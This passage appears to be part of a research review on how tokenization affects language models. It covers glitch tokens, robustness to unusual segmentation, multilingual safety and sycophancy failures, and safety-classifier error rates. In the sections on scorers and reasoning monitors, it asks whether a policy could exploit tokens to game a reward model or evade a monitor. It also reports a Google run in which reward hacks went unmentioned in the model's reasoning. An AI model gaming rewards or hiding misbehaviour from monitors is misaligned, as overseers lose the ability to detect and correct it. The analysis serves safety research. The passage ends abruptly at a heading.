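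Across the ten models, this method repaired 85% of glitch tokens on average and cut their share of the vocabulary from 14.9% to 2.3%. Normal tokens were unaffected, since the method never replaces them. GlitchCleaner, which adds a small trained component inside the model, repaired 71% in the same comparison, although Fan and colleagues had reported 87% in their own tests. Some glitch tokens have no alternative spelling in the vocabulary. In Qwen3.8-27B, these are 5% of the glitch tokens, mostly short units or single bytes. The replacement table also has to be rebuilt whenever the model's weights change.

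The repair is strong evidence that tokenization causes these failures, because it changes only the token IDs and not the text. On a random sample of glitch tokens in five models, it raised average accuracy at answering questions about a name, copying a sentence and completing code from 45% to 68%. It also reduced the rate at which three models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests containing glitch tokens, from 23% to 6%. These inputs came from the researchers, not from a policy in training.

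Tang and colleagues also cite reports of glitch tokens in closed models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. The Opus 5 report seems to describe a different problem. According to *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, the model treats a short prompt in ordinary words as unfinished and continues it, which does not require an under-trained token.

### What a scorer might do with such a token

A reward model probably inherits the under-trained tokens of the language model it is built from. Further training on human preferences is unlikely to help much, because strings that are rare in the language model's enormous training text will be even rarer in a collection of rated answers. EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* offers some support for this. OpenAI's instruction-tuned GPT-3 models reacted to anomalous tokens so much like their base models that several could be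 matched to the base model they came from.

The scorer's reaction to such a token is therefore unpredictable. But a policy would benefit only if the error raised the score fairly consistently across prompts, and by enough to outweigh the loss in quality from the odd text.

The damage may also be limited to the token itself. Tang and colleagues asked three models questions about the ordinary words surrounding a glitch token. Accuracy averaged 89% and changed by no more than 0.2 percentage points in any model after the repair. A judge that misreads one username in a long answer may well grade the rest correctly. This evidence applies less well to reward models, because they reduce the whole response to one number, which a small disturbance could still shift.

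A policy would also have to write the token. If it shares the scorer's vocabulary and similar training data, the token is probably under-trained in the policy too, and the policy will almost never produce it. If the token's probability is one in 100 million at each position, a training run that samples a billion tokens would contain it about ten times. If training raised that probability to one half, a KL penalty with β = 0.01 would subtract about 0.18 points of reward each time the token appeared.

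An under-trained token can still reach the scorer in two ways. The policy can spell the string with ordinary tokens, which a scorer that encodes the text again will merge into the under-trained one. Or the two models may have different vocabularies, so that a string the policy writes routinely is a single under-trained token for the scorer. Code is a likely place for both because it contains many unusual names. Under Tang and colleagues' broad definition of a glitch token, 7.6% of the problems in a programming benchmark contained one, compared with 0.6% of those in a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Even so, the tokens rarely affected the result. Across four benchmarks and ten models, the repair changed whether the answer was correct in only 7 of the 489 problems it was applied to.

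None of these audits measures how a reward model scores under-trained tokens. There is a little more evidence for classifiers. Tang, Qi and colleagues report in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (2026) that the safety risks of glitch tokens carry over to other model families and to moderation systems. Developers can also introduce harmful tokens by moving a vocabulary from one model to another, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places*.

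## Experiments that change the tokens and keep the text

Ordinary, well-trained tokens can also cause scoring errors when they appear in unfamiliar combinations. Experimenters measure this effect by splitting the same text into tokens in different ways and comparing the model's answers. Like the vocabulary audits, these experiments use general language models, so they provide only indirect evidence about scorers.

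### Twenty benchmarks with odd segmentations

Zheng and colleagues tested three small instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks. They segmented each question in three ways: into canonical tokens, into smaller tokens made by randomly splitting the canonical ones, and into single characters. The models had no extra training on the noncanonical segmentations. The table shows the share of its canonical score that each model kept with those segmentations, averaged over the benchmarks.

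| Model | Random segmentation | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These averages overstate how well the weakest model held up, because many of the benchmarks are multiple choice and guessing earns points. On MMLU, an exam-style benchmark with four options per question, OLMo 2 fell from 59.5% to 30.4% when the text was tokenized into single characters. It kept about half its score, but guessing would give 25%, so it lost most of its lead over guessing. Qwen2.5 fell only from 71.7% to 64.4%.

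The models' performance fell further as the segmentation got finer. A policy that occasionally writes one word as two tokens would be at the mild end of this range, where performance fell only slightly.

### How a model reads a split word

Models seem to handle text split into single characters by putting the words back together internally. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models such text and compared the internal state at each character with the embeddings of all tokens in the vocabulary. They counted a canonical token as recovered if it was among the five best matches at any position in the text. At the best layer, the models recovered between 51% and 97% of the canonical tokens, depending on the model and benchmark.

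To test whether the models use the recovered words, Yang and colleagues removed the part of the internal state that pointed towards each word. Accuracy dropped substantially when they did this from an early layer onwards, but hardly at all when they started at a late layer. Blocking the flow of information between a word's characters in the early layers also reduced both recovery and accuracy. The models apparently assemble the word early on and then process it much as if they had received the usual token.

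Larger models are better at this, at least within a family. On an easy science benchmark, Qwen2.5 lost 24.5 percentage points at 1.5 billion parameters when it read single characters, 6.7 at 3 billion and 2.3 at 7 billion. But an early 7-billion-parameter Mistral model lost 58.4 points. Llama 3.2 3B recovered more of the tokens than Qwen2.5 7B (70% against 54%) and still lost 35.8 points, so recovery alone doesn't explain the differences between families either.

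Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, followed OLMo 2 7B through training to see when the ability appears. They measured how far the model's internal state moves when only the segmentation of a prompt changes. In most layers, this distance shrank during pretraining but never reached zero. The model's success on re-segmented programming problems rose slowly during pretraining and jumped with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage that trains a model on example instructions and good responses. Its success on canonical prompts jumped at the same time, so the improvement may largely reflect the model getting better at programming.

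### Why base models answer with nonsense

Base models, which have only been through pretraining, do much worse. When Zheng and colleagues gave them instructions split into single-character tokens, at most 32% of the words in their answers were among the 10,000 most common English words. One answer to a request for a recipe began "I aam glade tio hear".

The base models had nevertheless understood the words. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B could repeat a word given in an odd segmentation 90.8% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version 92.0%. Zheng and colleagues also showed both versions a misspelled word in canonical tokens next to the correct spelling in odd tokens, and asked which was misspelled. The base version was right 48.2% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 55.8%, where guessing would give 50%. Both models apparently treat an odd segmentation as a typo. A base model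 continues text in the style of its prompt, so it adds more "typos", whereas an instruction-tuned model has learned to reply fluently however badly the question is written.

A training experiment supports this explanation. After normal SFT, a small Llama model scored 0.79 on the spelling measure when it answered instructions split into single characters. The score was 0.07 if the SFT data joined instruction and response without a separator, and 0.18 if the data had the usual separators but the "instruction" was the first part of the response. The model has to learn that the oddly split text belongs to someone else's turn.

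This limits what the benchmark results imply about a policy in training. The odd tokens in those tests were in the user's question, but a policy that writes an odd segmentation has to continue its own text. That is closer to the base model's situation, so the policy's answer might get worse after an odd token even if the same token in a question would do no harm. Zheng and colleagues did not test this, but they found that the models consistently replied in canonical tokens, however the question was segmented.

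### Tasks where another segmentation helps

A non-canonical segmentation sometimes works better than the canonical one. Zheng and colleagues picked four tasks where they expected a different segmentation to help Llama 3.1 8B, and it helped in all four.

| Task | Alternative segmentation | Canonical accuracy | Alternative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting a letter in a word | Single characters | 66.5% | 73.5% |
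| Finding words to fit an acronym | Single characters | 49.7% | 57.4% |
| Choosing the right description of some code | Single characters | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers | Digits grouped from the right | 36.5% | 70.2% |

The way digits are grouped explains the arithmetic result. Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so it splits 1000000 into 100, 000 and 0. Grouping from the right gives 1, 000 and 000, so the splits fall at the same place values in every number.

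A policy could therefore earn more reward by changing its segmentation without exploiting anything. If grouping digits differently helps it calculate, the higher reward reflects better answers. An experimenter who finds non-canonical tokens in a trained policy's output would have to rule out this explanation before calling them evidence of reward hacking.

Random changes occasionally help too. Jain and colleagues gave OLMo 2 many random segmentations of each programming problem, and it solved some problems that it never solved from the canonical segmentation. Overall, though, it solved more problems when they kept the canonical segmentation and sampled several answers.

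### Robustness in other languages

English makes up a large share of most training data, so models get more training on English words than on words in other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the test on 27 languages and six tasks, including school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge. They re-segmented the whole prompt except for the system prompt and special tokens, drawing at random from all valid segmentations with five random seeds. The table shows the average fall in score relative to the canonical segmentation.

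| Model | Random segmentation | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama's loss under random segmentation is about twice what Zheng and colleagues found in English, but the two studies used different tasks and sampling methods. Comparing languages within the newer study is more reliable.

Ghosh and Jyothi split the same text into different tokens, keeping the new segmentations at most 5% longer than the canonical one to check whether longer input was causing the losses in accuracy. On a science benchmark, Qwen3's accuracy barely changed in English (88.0% to 87.9%) or Chinese (86.9% to 86.7%) and rose slightly in French, but it fell from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian and from 57.6% to 50.8% in Nepali.

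Less than half of the performance gap seems to remain at equal length, judging by Ghosh and Jyothi's figures, although they conclude that most of it does. Averaged over the 24 languages, accuracy fell from 78.3% to about 75.5% with length-matched segmentations and to 71.8% with unrestricted random ones. Matching length doesn't cleanly separate its effect from that of segmentation, because a sequence of nearly canonical length probably also shares most of its tokens with the canonical one.

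It is unclear why re-segmentation hurts accuracy more in some languages than in others. Ghosh and Jyothi point to fragmentation, the average number of tokens per word in the canonical segmentation. They fitted a logistic regression to predict whether a model answers a re-segmented question correctly, given its canonical answer and the question's fragmentation. One extra token per word cut the odds of a correct answer by about two-thirds in English, but by only about 13% in Basque and Italian. They say they can't separate the effects of vocabulary, training data and other differences between languages.

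A policy also has far fewer segmentations to choose from in some languages. The Qwen3 tokenizer splits Gujarati almost into single characters, so a typical sentence has only about 13 valid segmentations, compared with around 10⁶⁰ under Gemma 3's tokenizer. Ghosh and Jyothi left Gujarati and eight similar languages out of their main comparison for this reason.

### When the text changes a little

A typo changes both the text and the tokens, and a single wrong letter can change several tokens. In the toy vocabulary, "hen" is one token, but "ten" has to be split into t, e and n. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) measured how many tokens such edits change in five families of tokenizers. Replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while deleting a whole word changed only 1.0 to 1.7.

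They then tested nine sentence-embedding models, which turn a sentence into a single vector so that software can compare meanings. All nine kept 87% to 89% of their normal performance when 10% of the words were deleted, but 51% to 63% when 10% of the characters were replaced. Models with the same tokenizer reacted more similarly to replaced characters than models with different tokenizers. Eighteen language models showed a weaker version of the same pattern.

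The larger loss is not all due to tokenization, because replacing 10% of characters damages about 41% of five-letter words, whereas deleting 10% of words affects 10% of them. Tao and colleagues ran a fairer test, comparing a model that reads single characters with three that read tokens, after giving all four the same final training. With 10% of characters replaced, the character model kept 70% of its performance and the others kept 49% to 55%. Misspelled text is harder to read even without re-segmentation, and re-segmentation probably makes it harder still.

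Some changes to a program's text don't affect what it does. In *TokDrift*, Li, Deng and Nie (2025) added optional spaces to programs or changed the style of variable names, then asked nine models to fix, summarise or translate the code. In one example, a model mistranslated a program containing ".factorial", which its tokenizer split into ".factor" and "ial". Adding a space after the dot made "factorial" a single token, and the model translated the program correctly.

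For the strongest model, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, such changes turned a right answer wrong or a wrong one right in 6.09% of affected cases, and in up to 60% under one rule. No rule moved average accuracy across the models by more than 2.9 points, because many of the gains and losses cancelled out. An average can therefore hide individual errors that a policy might exploit. If an LLM judge is similarly sensitive, a policy could influence its verdict by changing formatting.

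None of these comparisons changes the tokenizer while holding the rest of the model constant. For *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained 14 models of about a billion parameters each, with the same architecture, data sources and starting values but different existing tokenizers. They tested the models on about 5,000 questions in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish, with changes such as typos, missing accents and unusual Unicode characters.

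On average, these changes cut accuracy by 24% relative to the clean questions. The drop ranged from 17% for the model using TokenMonster, a tokenizer with an English-only vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, to 27% for the one using Mistral's Tekken. Typos and similar noise lowered accuracy by 15% in English and 21% in the other languages. The tokenizer mattered most for decorative Unicode lettering, which lowered accuracy by 53% on average but reduced it by only 11% with the XGLM tokenizer, because XGLM converts such characters to plain ones before splitting the text.

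Much of the difference between tokenizers thus comes from how they clean up text, not where they split it. TokenMonster's lead is also hard to interpret because its model did worse on the clean questions and so had less accuracy to lose. Altıntaş and colleagues trained models of three sizes with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer and found average accuracy losses of 26%, 26% and 22% at 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Size seems to help less here than it did with pure re-segmentation in Qwen2.5, but the *TokSuite* models were all base models.

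### Behaviour learned late in training

A model can understand a re-segmented sentence and still not behave as its developers trained it to. Training after pretraining is much shorter, so what the model learns during it may be tied more closely to canonical token sequences.

Late training probably carries over better to other segmentations when it is broad. Models learn to follow instructions late in training, from canonically tokenized text, yet the stronger ones follow re-segmented instructions well. Narrower changes are more fragile. Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) found in *The Tokens Remember* that localized edits and deletions of a model's knowledge often fail to hold when the same text is segmented differently.

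A reward model also learns scoring late in training, from varied responses that normally have canonical tokenization. It might encode the meaning of a re-segmented answer correctly and still give it the wrong score. The same concern applies to safety classifiers. Training only on canonical tokenization seems to be part of the cause, since *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on random segmentations makes models considerably more robust.

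### Odd boundaries where the model starts writing

Models perform much worse when the odd boundary is at the end of the prompt, where they have to produce the next token. If a prompt ends in "T" and the right continuation is "he", a model trained on the toy tokenizer's output has never seen those two tokens in sequence, because "The" was always one token. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) tested this with German text. Llama 3.1 8B continued 88.4% of prompts correctly when they ended at a token boundary, but 27.1% when they ended at a word boundary inside a token.

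The tokenization of a single space can change a model's benchmark score. Many benchmarks end each prompt with "Answer:" and compare the probabilities of the letters A to D as the next token. The space before the letter can be a separate token at the end of the prompt, or part of the letter's token, as in the canonical segmentation. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared these two options in 15 models. On MMLU, putting the space in the letter's token raised accuracy in every model, by 0.1 to 2.5 points, and moved Qwen2.5 72B ahead of Llama 3.1 70B. On another benchmark, Qwen2.5 72B improved by more than 11%.

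An LLM judge that gives its verdict as a single letter could have the same problem, but the developer sets that format, so a policy has no direct way to exploit it. The effect may also be smaller for a judge that reasons first. When Llama 3.1 8B worked through each question before answering, its gain on MMLU shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5 and was no longer statistically significant.

### Segmentations that a model chooses itself

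In all of these experiments, the experimenter chose the segmentation or the change to the text, so the results don't show whether a policy would write such tokens or discover which ones raise its score. Most also measure lost accuracy, but a policy would benefit only from a segmentation that raises its score.

In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) studied segmentations that models produced themselves. In more than 11,000 trials, they marked words in news articles and asked ten open models to replace them. Sometimes a model wrote the same word again in different tokens. For example, "unbelievable" went in as one token and came back as "un", "bel" and "ievable". In other cases, the only change was whether the word's token included a space.

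Ayoobi and colleagues call these "phantom edits" and argue that the models mistake a change of tokens for a change of word. But a model that failed to replace a word and happened to copy it in unusual tokens would produce the same output. When the researchers blocked those tokens, the models often did replace the word, but blocking a copy would encourage a different word under either explanation. The trials do show that models sometimes write even ordinary English words in non-canonical tokens, without any reward for doing so.

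## Tests of safety classifiers and reasoning monitors

A safety classifier that receives text tokenizes it again, so it gets the canonical segmentation regardless of which tokens the chat model produced. Its tokens can still differ from the ones the chat model would use for the same text. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from the company Astroware AI, describes a classifier built on Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, which a developer could place in front of any company's chat model. If the two have different vocabularies, a name that is one token for the chat model might be four for the classifier.

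Classifiers also learn to label text from far less data than pretraining uses. HaloGuard learned from about 1.2 million prompts. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, trained a classifier on some 30,000 examples in each of 13 languages. Few such examples contain rare names, unusual spellings or small languages, so the classifier gets little training in labeling them. HaloGuard's training inputs were also capped at 1,200 tokens, and a text reaches that limit sooner in a language that needs more tokens for the same content.

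Changing only how a text is split into tokens can change how a classifier labels it. People find such cases by searching for them, so the cases are weak evidence of how often classifiers err on ordinary text. Comparisons between languages are better evidence, because tokenizers split ordinary text much more finely in some languages than in others.

### A model that separates the causes

When a model answers a harmful request in Swahili that it would refuse in English, the cause could be weak safety training in Swahili, a bad translation of the request, or the way the tokenizer splits the text. The failure rate alone doesn't distinguish these causes. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate some of them in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* They tested whether chat models refuse harmful requests, not whether a separate classifier catches them, but a classifier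 could fail for the same reasons.

The researchers gave 315 requests, each in ten languages, to 61 model configurations from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. Each configuration answered every version ten times, which produced 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded the responses, and two people who checked a sample of 300 agreed with its safe-or-unsafe labels at least 93% of the time.

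The analysis uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. Here the "students" are model configurations and the "questions" are harmful requests. The probability of a safe response is

P(safe) = σ(α · [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ is the logistic function.

| Term | Differs between | What it stands for |
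|---|---|---|
| θ | Models | How reliably the model refuses harmful requests in general |
| δ | Models and languages | How much safer the model is in this language than in English |
| β | Requests | How hard the request is to handle safely in English |
| γ | Languages | The extra difficulty of the language for every model |
| τ | Requests and languages | The extra difficulty of this request in this language |
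| α | Requests | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones |

For English, δ, γ and τ are zero. If α = 1, θ = 3 and β = 1, the model responds safely in English with probability σ(2), or 88%. If Swahili has δ = −0.5, γ = 0.3 and τ = 0.2, the probability falls to σ(2.5 − 1.5), or 73%. Half of the decline comes from this model's weakness in Swahili, and the rest comes from the language and the translated request.

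δ and τ can be told apart because a negative δ makes one model worse on every Swahili request, while a high τ makes every model worse on one Swahili request. To keep τ separate from γ, Zhang and colleagues chose 40 requests whose difficulty varied little between languages and held their τ close to zero. They also used a statistical assumption that shrinks the other values of τ towards zero unless the data clearly support a larger one. Separating γ from δ is harder. If all models are worse in Swahili, raising γ or lowering every δ by the same amount gives identical predictions, so the split depends on the assumptions, not the data.

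The method has no separate term for tokenization. If every model's tokenizer splits Javanese into small pieces, any harm would probably appear in γ. If only one model's tokenizer does, the harm would appear in that model's δ. A single badly split word would raise τ. The method can therefore show where tokenization might matter, but not that it is the cause.

The estimates of τ suggest some other causes. Of the requests outside the group of 40, 44% were harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English. The share was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. Among the requests with the most extreme τ, Zhang and colleagues found six serious mistranslations, including one that changed hot-wiring a car to warming it. They also asked native speakers to review 30 extreme cases with perfect translations, and 12 contained a concept or framing that did not carry over to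 the other culture. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ overall.

### Models that were less safe in English

Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed most often in English, which most tokenizers handle efficiently. This suggests that finely split text is not the main reason for unsafe answers. Grok had the largest gap in this direction, giving unsafe answers to 22.0% of English requests and 12.3% of Bengali ones, averaged over its configurations. Many GPT models followed the more familiar pattern and failed most often in Swahili or Javanese.

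The 22 configurations are not independent cases, because Zhang and colleagues ran 16 models at up to four sampling settings each. They consist of all the Grok and DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude ones, so the result is better evidence about a few model families than about language models in general.

One possible explanation is that Grok did not understand the Bengali requests and gave harmless but useless answers. Zhang and colleagues found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of Grok's responses. After they corrected for these, the failure rate in English was still 6 to 9 percentage points higher than in every low-resource language. They also read 300 request-response pairs from the configurations that did worst in English. The English answers complied in detail, while those in low-resource languages were short refusals.

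The requests were also originally written in English, so they may work better in English. Zhang and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because they found the same number of reversals, 22 out of 53, on a second dataset with a different translation method. This is weaker support than it seems, because the requests in the second dataset were also translated.

The second dataset counts against an explanation based on tokenizers. Eight Grok configurations that did worst in English on the first dataset no longer did so on the second, while eight GPT configurations now did. Their tokenizers had not changed between the two tests, so the choice of requests must have mattered. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model families' safety training may have had different aims, but say they cannot explain the mechanism. Splitting text into smaller tokens could still make some answers less safe,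 if other influences sometimes outweigh this effect.

### The fragmentation hypothesis

Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, argue that tokenization matters a great deal to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. They hypothesize that splitting a word into many tokens gives the model a poorer internal representation of the word's meaning. On this account, the model then fails to recognise when its safety training should apply, and falls back on agreeing.

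They tested six open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters on 38 languages. Each test case had a user's opinion and two prewritten responses, one that agreed and one that disagreed or refused. The models did not write anything. For each response, Shah and colleagues computed the average log-probability per token,

S = (1/N) · Σ log P(token)

where N is the number of tokens in the response, and counted the model as sycophantic if the agreeing response had the higher average. The table shows how often that happened. "Zero-shot" languages are five languages almost absent from the data that teaches models to follow instructions: Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia.

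| Model | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Zero-shot languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

The gap in sycophancy between high-resource and zero-shot languages was about as large for dangerous topics as for harmless ones. To test whether tokenization was related to this gap, Shah and colleagues measured fertility, the average number of tokens per word. In general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen, languages with higher fertility also had more sycophancy. Sarvam-M and Gemma 3 were no more sycophantic in the low-resource languages, many of them Indian, than in the high-resource ones. Shah and colleagues credit tokenizers that handle Indian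 scripts efficiently, and treat the return of sycophancy in Khmer and Lao as evidence that tokenization is a cause.

The results do not support the claim that fragmentation causes sycophancy. Shah and colleagues say that Sarvam-M and Gemma 3 had training data aimed at these languages, so either the training data or the tokenizer could explain the low sycophancy rates. Khmer and Lao have neither targeted training data nor efficient tokenization. The plots for Sarvam-M and Gemma 3 also show no clear relationship between fertility and sycophancy. If fragmentation were the cause, sycophancy should rise with fertility within Sarvam-M as well, from the efficiently encoded Indian languages to the fragmented zero-shot ones.

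The fertility measure is also misleading for some languages, because it counts tokens per word and treats any text between two spaces as a word. Khmer, Lao and Burmese, three of the five zero-shot languages, normally have no spaces between words, so a "word" in these languages can be a whole phrase. Their fertility would be high even with an efficient tokenizer.

A regression in the same paper predicts each language's sycophancy rate from its resource level, language family and script. The regression does not include fertility. Family and script improve the fit in all six models, but the 38 languages belong to 10 families and use 18 scripts, so adding this many categories would improve the fit somewhat even if they had no real effect.

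The sycophancy score depends on how the text is split into tokens. Suppose the agreeing response has a total log-probability of −30 over 15 tokens, an average of −2.0, and the disagreeing one has −27 over 12 tokens, an average of −2.25. The disagreeing response is more probable as a whole, but the model counts as sycophantic because the agreeing response has the higher average. If another tokenizer split the disagreeing response into 15 tokens with the same total, its average would be −1.8 and the result would flip, even though neither response had become more or less probable.

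A model that understood nothing might also choose at random and score about 50%. Three of the six models score between 55% and 57% in the zero-shot languages, so much of the increase could come from lost comprehension rather than a stronger tendency to agree with the user. Random choice doesn't explain why several models exceeded 70% on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao. But in the published examples, the agreeing response begins with "Yes" and repeats much of the user's wording, which probably makes it easier to predict for a model with little ability in the language.

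Sycophancy clearly increases in languages with little training data. To test whether fragmentation contributes, researchers would have to train models on the same data with different tokenizers, as Altıntaş and colleagues did for accuracy, and then give those models the same safety training.

### Misses and false alarms in a classifier

*HaloGuard 1.0* gives a dedicated classifier's error rates separately for several languages. The classifier reads only users' prompts and has versions with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. In the table, a false alarm is a safe prompt that the classifier flagged, and a miss is a harmful prompt that it passed.

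| Languages | False alarms, 0.8B | Misses, 0.8B | False alarms, 4B | Misses, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| European | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| Hindi | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
| Thai | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |

The report labels the last two groups "Indic" and "Southeast Asian", but its overall averages match the 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts, a public benchmark, if the Indic group contains only Hindi and the Southeast Asian group only Thai.

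The report concludes that the smaller classifier has a much higher false-alarm rate for every other language group than for English, but its 4.3% figure for English comes from a separate set of English benchmarks. Within the multilingual test, the rates for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic are almost the same as for English, and the rates for the European languages are lower. An unfamiliar script is therefore not enough to cause the problem. The exceptions are Hindi and Thai, where the smaller classifier flags about two-thirds of safe prompts.

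Some of the misses may be labelling mistakes in the benchmark. When Astroware reviewed errors on its English tests, it judged that 77% of the apparent misses were harmless prompts mislabelled as harmful. But it applied its own safety policy, and only 3% of the false alarms were labelling mistakes. PolyGuardPrompts also consists largely of translations of the same English prompts, so wrong labels should affect all its languages about equally.

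HaloGuard's developers attribute the errors to training data, and they have good evidence for one case. An early version of the training set contained translations of harmful prompts but not of harmless ones, so the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers then added translations of harmless prompts, which reduced the problem.

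Their explanation for Hindi and Thai is less convincing. They point out that harmful prompts make up only 28.7% of the Indic training data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, compared with 45.4% in English. But the share is even lower in the Chinese, Japanese and Korean group (25.4%), the European languages (26.7%) and the Arabic-script languages (27.7%), which all have far fewer false alarms. The Indic data also have the largest share of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones (55.4%), which are meant to prevent false alarms. The amount of data does not explain the difference either, since each of these groups except English averages between 1.3% and 1.7% of the training set per language.

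The developers also argue that the problem must lie in the data because the larger classifier has it too. But both sizes are built on Qwen3.5 models and trained on the same prompts. If they also share a tokenizer, as models of one family usually do, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the tokenizer. Ghosh and Jyothi found that the older Qwen3 tokenizer splits Gujarati, another Indian language, almost into single characters, so heavy splitting might contribute to the errors. The underlying models' pretraining or the translation quality could also be responsible. The cause remains unknown because *HaloGuard 1.0* does not relate its error rates to token counts.

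Tokenization might also help a classifier work in languages it was not trained on. Bansal and Mishra started from XLM-R, a model pretrained on 100 languages. They translated a set of prompts into all 100 and averaged the model's internal representations for each language. They grouped languages with similar averages into eight clusters and trained the classifier on one or two well-resourced languages from each. They credit its performance in other languages to shared vocabulary and similar scripts. For example, the classifier was trained on Hindi but not Marathi. Both use the Devanagari script, so training on Hindi also adjusts the embeddings of some tokens that occur in Marathi. But related languages are also similar in grammar and meaning, and the clusters do not separate these influences.

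None of these classifier errors came from a policy in training, but similar errors could affect one. If a developer used a response classifier with the same weakness as part of the reward, the policy would lose reward for many harmless answers in Hindi. It could learn to avoid the penalty by answering in English, without learning anything about tokens.

### Reasoning monitors

Language models that check text can fail badly in a language they were poorly trained on. HaloGuard's developers used a language model to check whether each translation of their training data kept the original meaning. In a trial with Amharic, the model rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review found to be accurate, and they turned the check off for that language. A reasoning monitor could have similar trouble if a model switched to such a language while reasoning. Mixed-language text might be harder still.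 The developers list it as a gap in HaloGuard's coverage because every translated training prompt is in a single language.

A monitor can misread text for reasons other than tokenization. The reasoning may be full of private abbreviations, jump between languages, or leave out important steps, and a human reader may struggle with all of these too. If a bilingual person can follow the reasoning and the monitor cannot, the monitor lacks some ability that the text requires, but that ability could still be knowledge of the language. Only a test that keeps the text fixed and changes the tokens would show whether tokenization is the cause.

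In one case from Google, the failure came from the wording. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on the effects of training directly on a model's written reasoning. Google studied this in a small run that was not part of any production model.

During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the solution features are a fair measure of how often the model hacked, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). A monitor that relied on the reasoning would have shown improvement while the behaviour got worse.

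Google also did a comparable run after hiding the reasoning from the training signal. In that run, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. Direct pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the change in the other run, although two runs are a small sample.

The tokenizer cannot explain this failure, because the reasoning no longer contained the admission. The policy only had to write fewer of the sentences that training discouraged, which did not require a rare token or an unusual segmentation. A language model can vary its wording far more easily than it can find a token that a particular monitor misclassifies. Cheng notes that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores higher than any current model on a test of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning.

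Neither Google's run nor the Amharic trial links a monitor's failure to tokenization. Almost all the evidence that tokenization could cause such failures comes from the tests of general language models. Those tests do not show that tokenization has ever caused a monitor to miss misbehaviour, or that a policy in ordinary training has learned to exploit tokenization to evade a monitor.

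## Measurements of token counts: languages, bills and length penalties

Token counts are easier to study than a monitor's mistakes, because anyone with a tokenizer can encode a text and its translation and compare the lengths.

### The token premium

A language's token premium is the number of tokens a text takes in that language divided by the number it takes in English. The shorter of the two versions of Chatzi and colleagues' German sentence about the Brazilian river took 26 tokens. If the English original takes 17, the premium for this pair is 26 / 17 = 1.53.

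One sentence is a small sample, so researchers use long texts with careful translations. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, counted tokens in 1,997 news sentences with Tekken, a tokenizer from the French company Mistral. The English text took 53,975 tokens and the French took 70,724, a premium of 1.31.

The ratio of foreign to English tokens depends on how one averages. Suppose one sentence pair has 10 English and 20 foreign tokens, and another has 100 and 110. The total counts give 130 / 110 = 1.18, but the average of the two ratios is (2.0 + 1.1) / 2 = 1.55. Serval uses totals, while *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) averages the ratios, which gives short sentences more weight.

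The idea dates from 2023. Serval credits Petrov and colleagues with naming the premium and finding values of up to 15. It credits Ahia and colleagues with connecting the premium to the prices customers pay.

### Measurements from 2026

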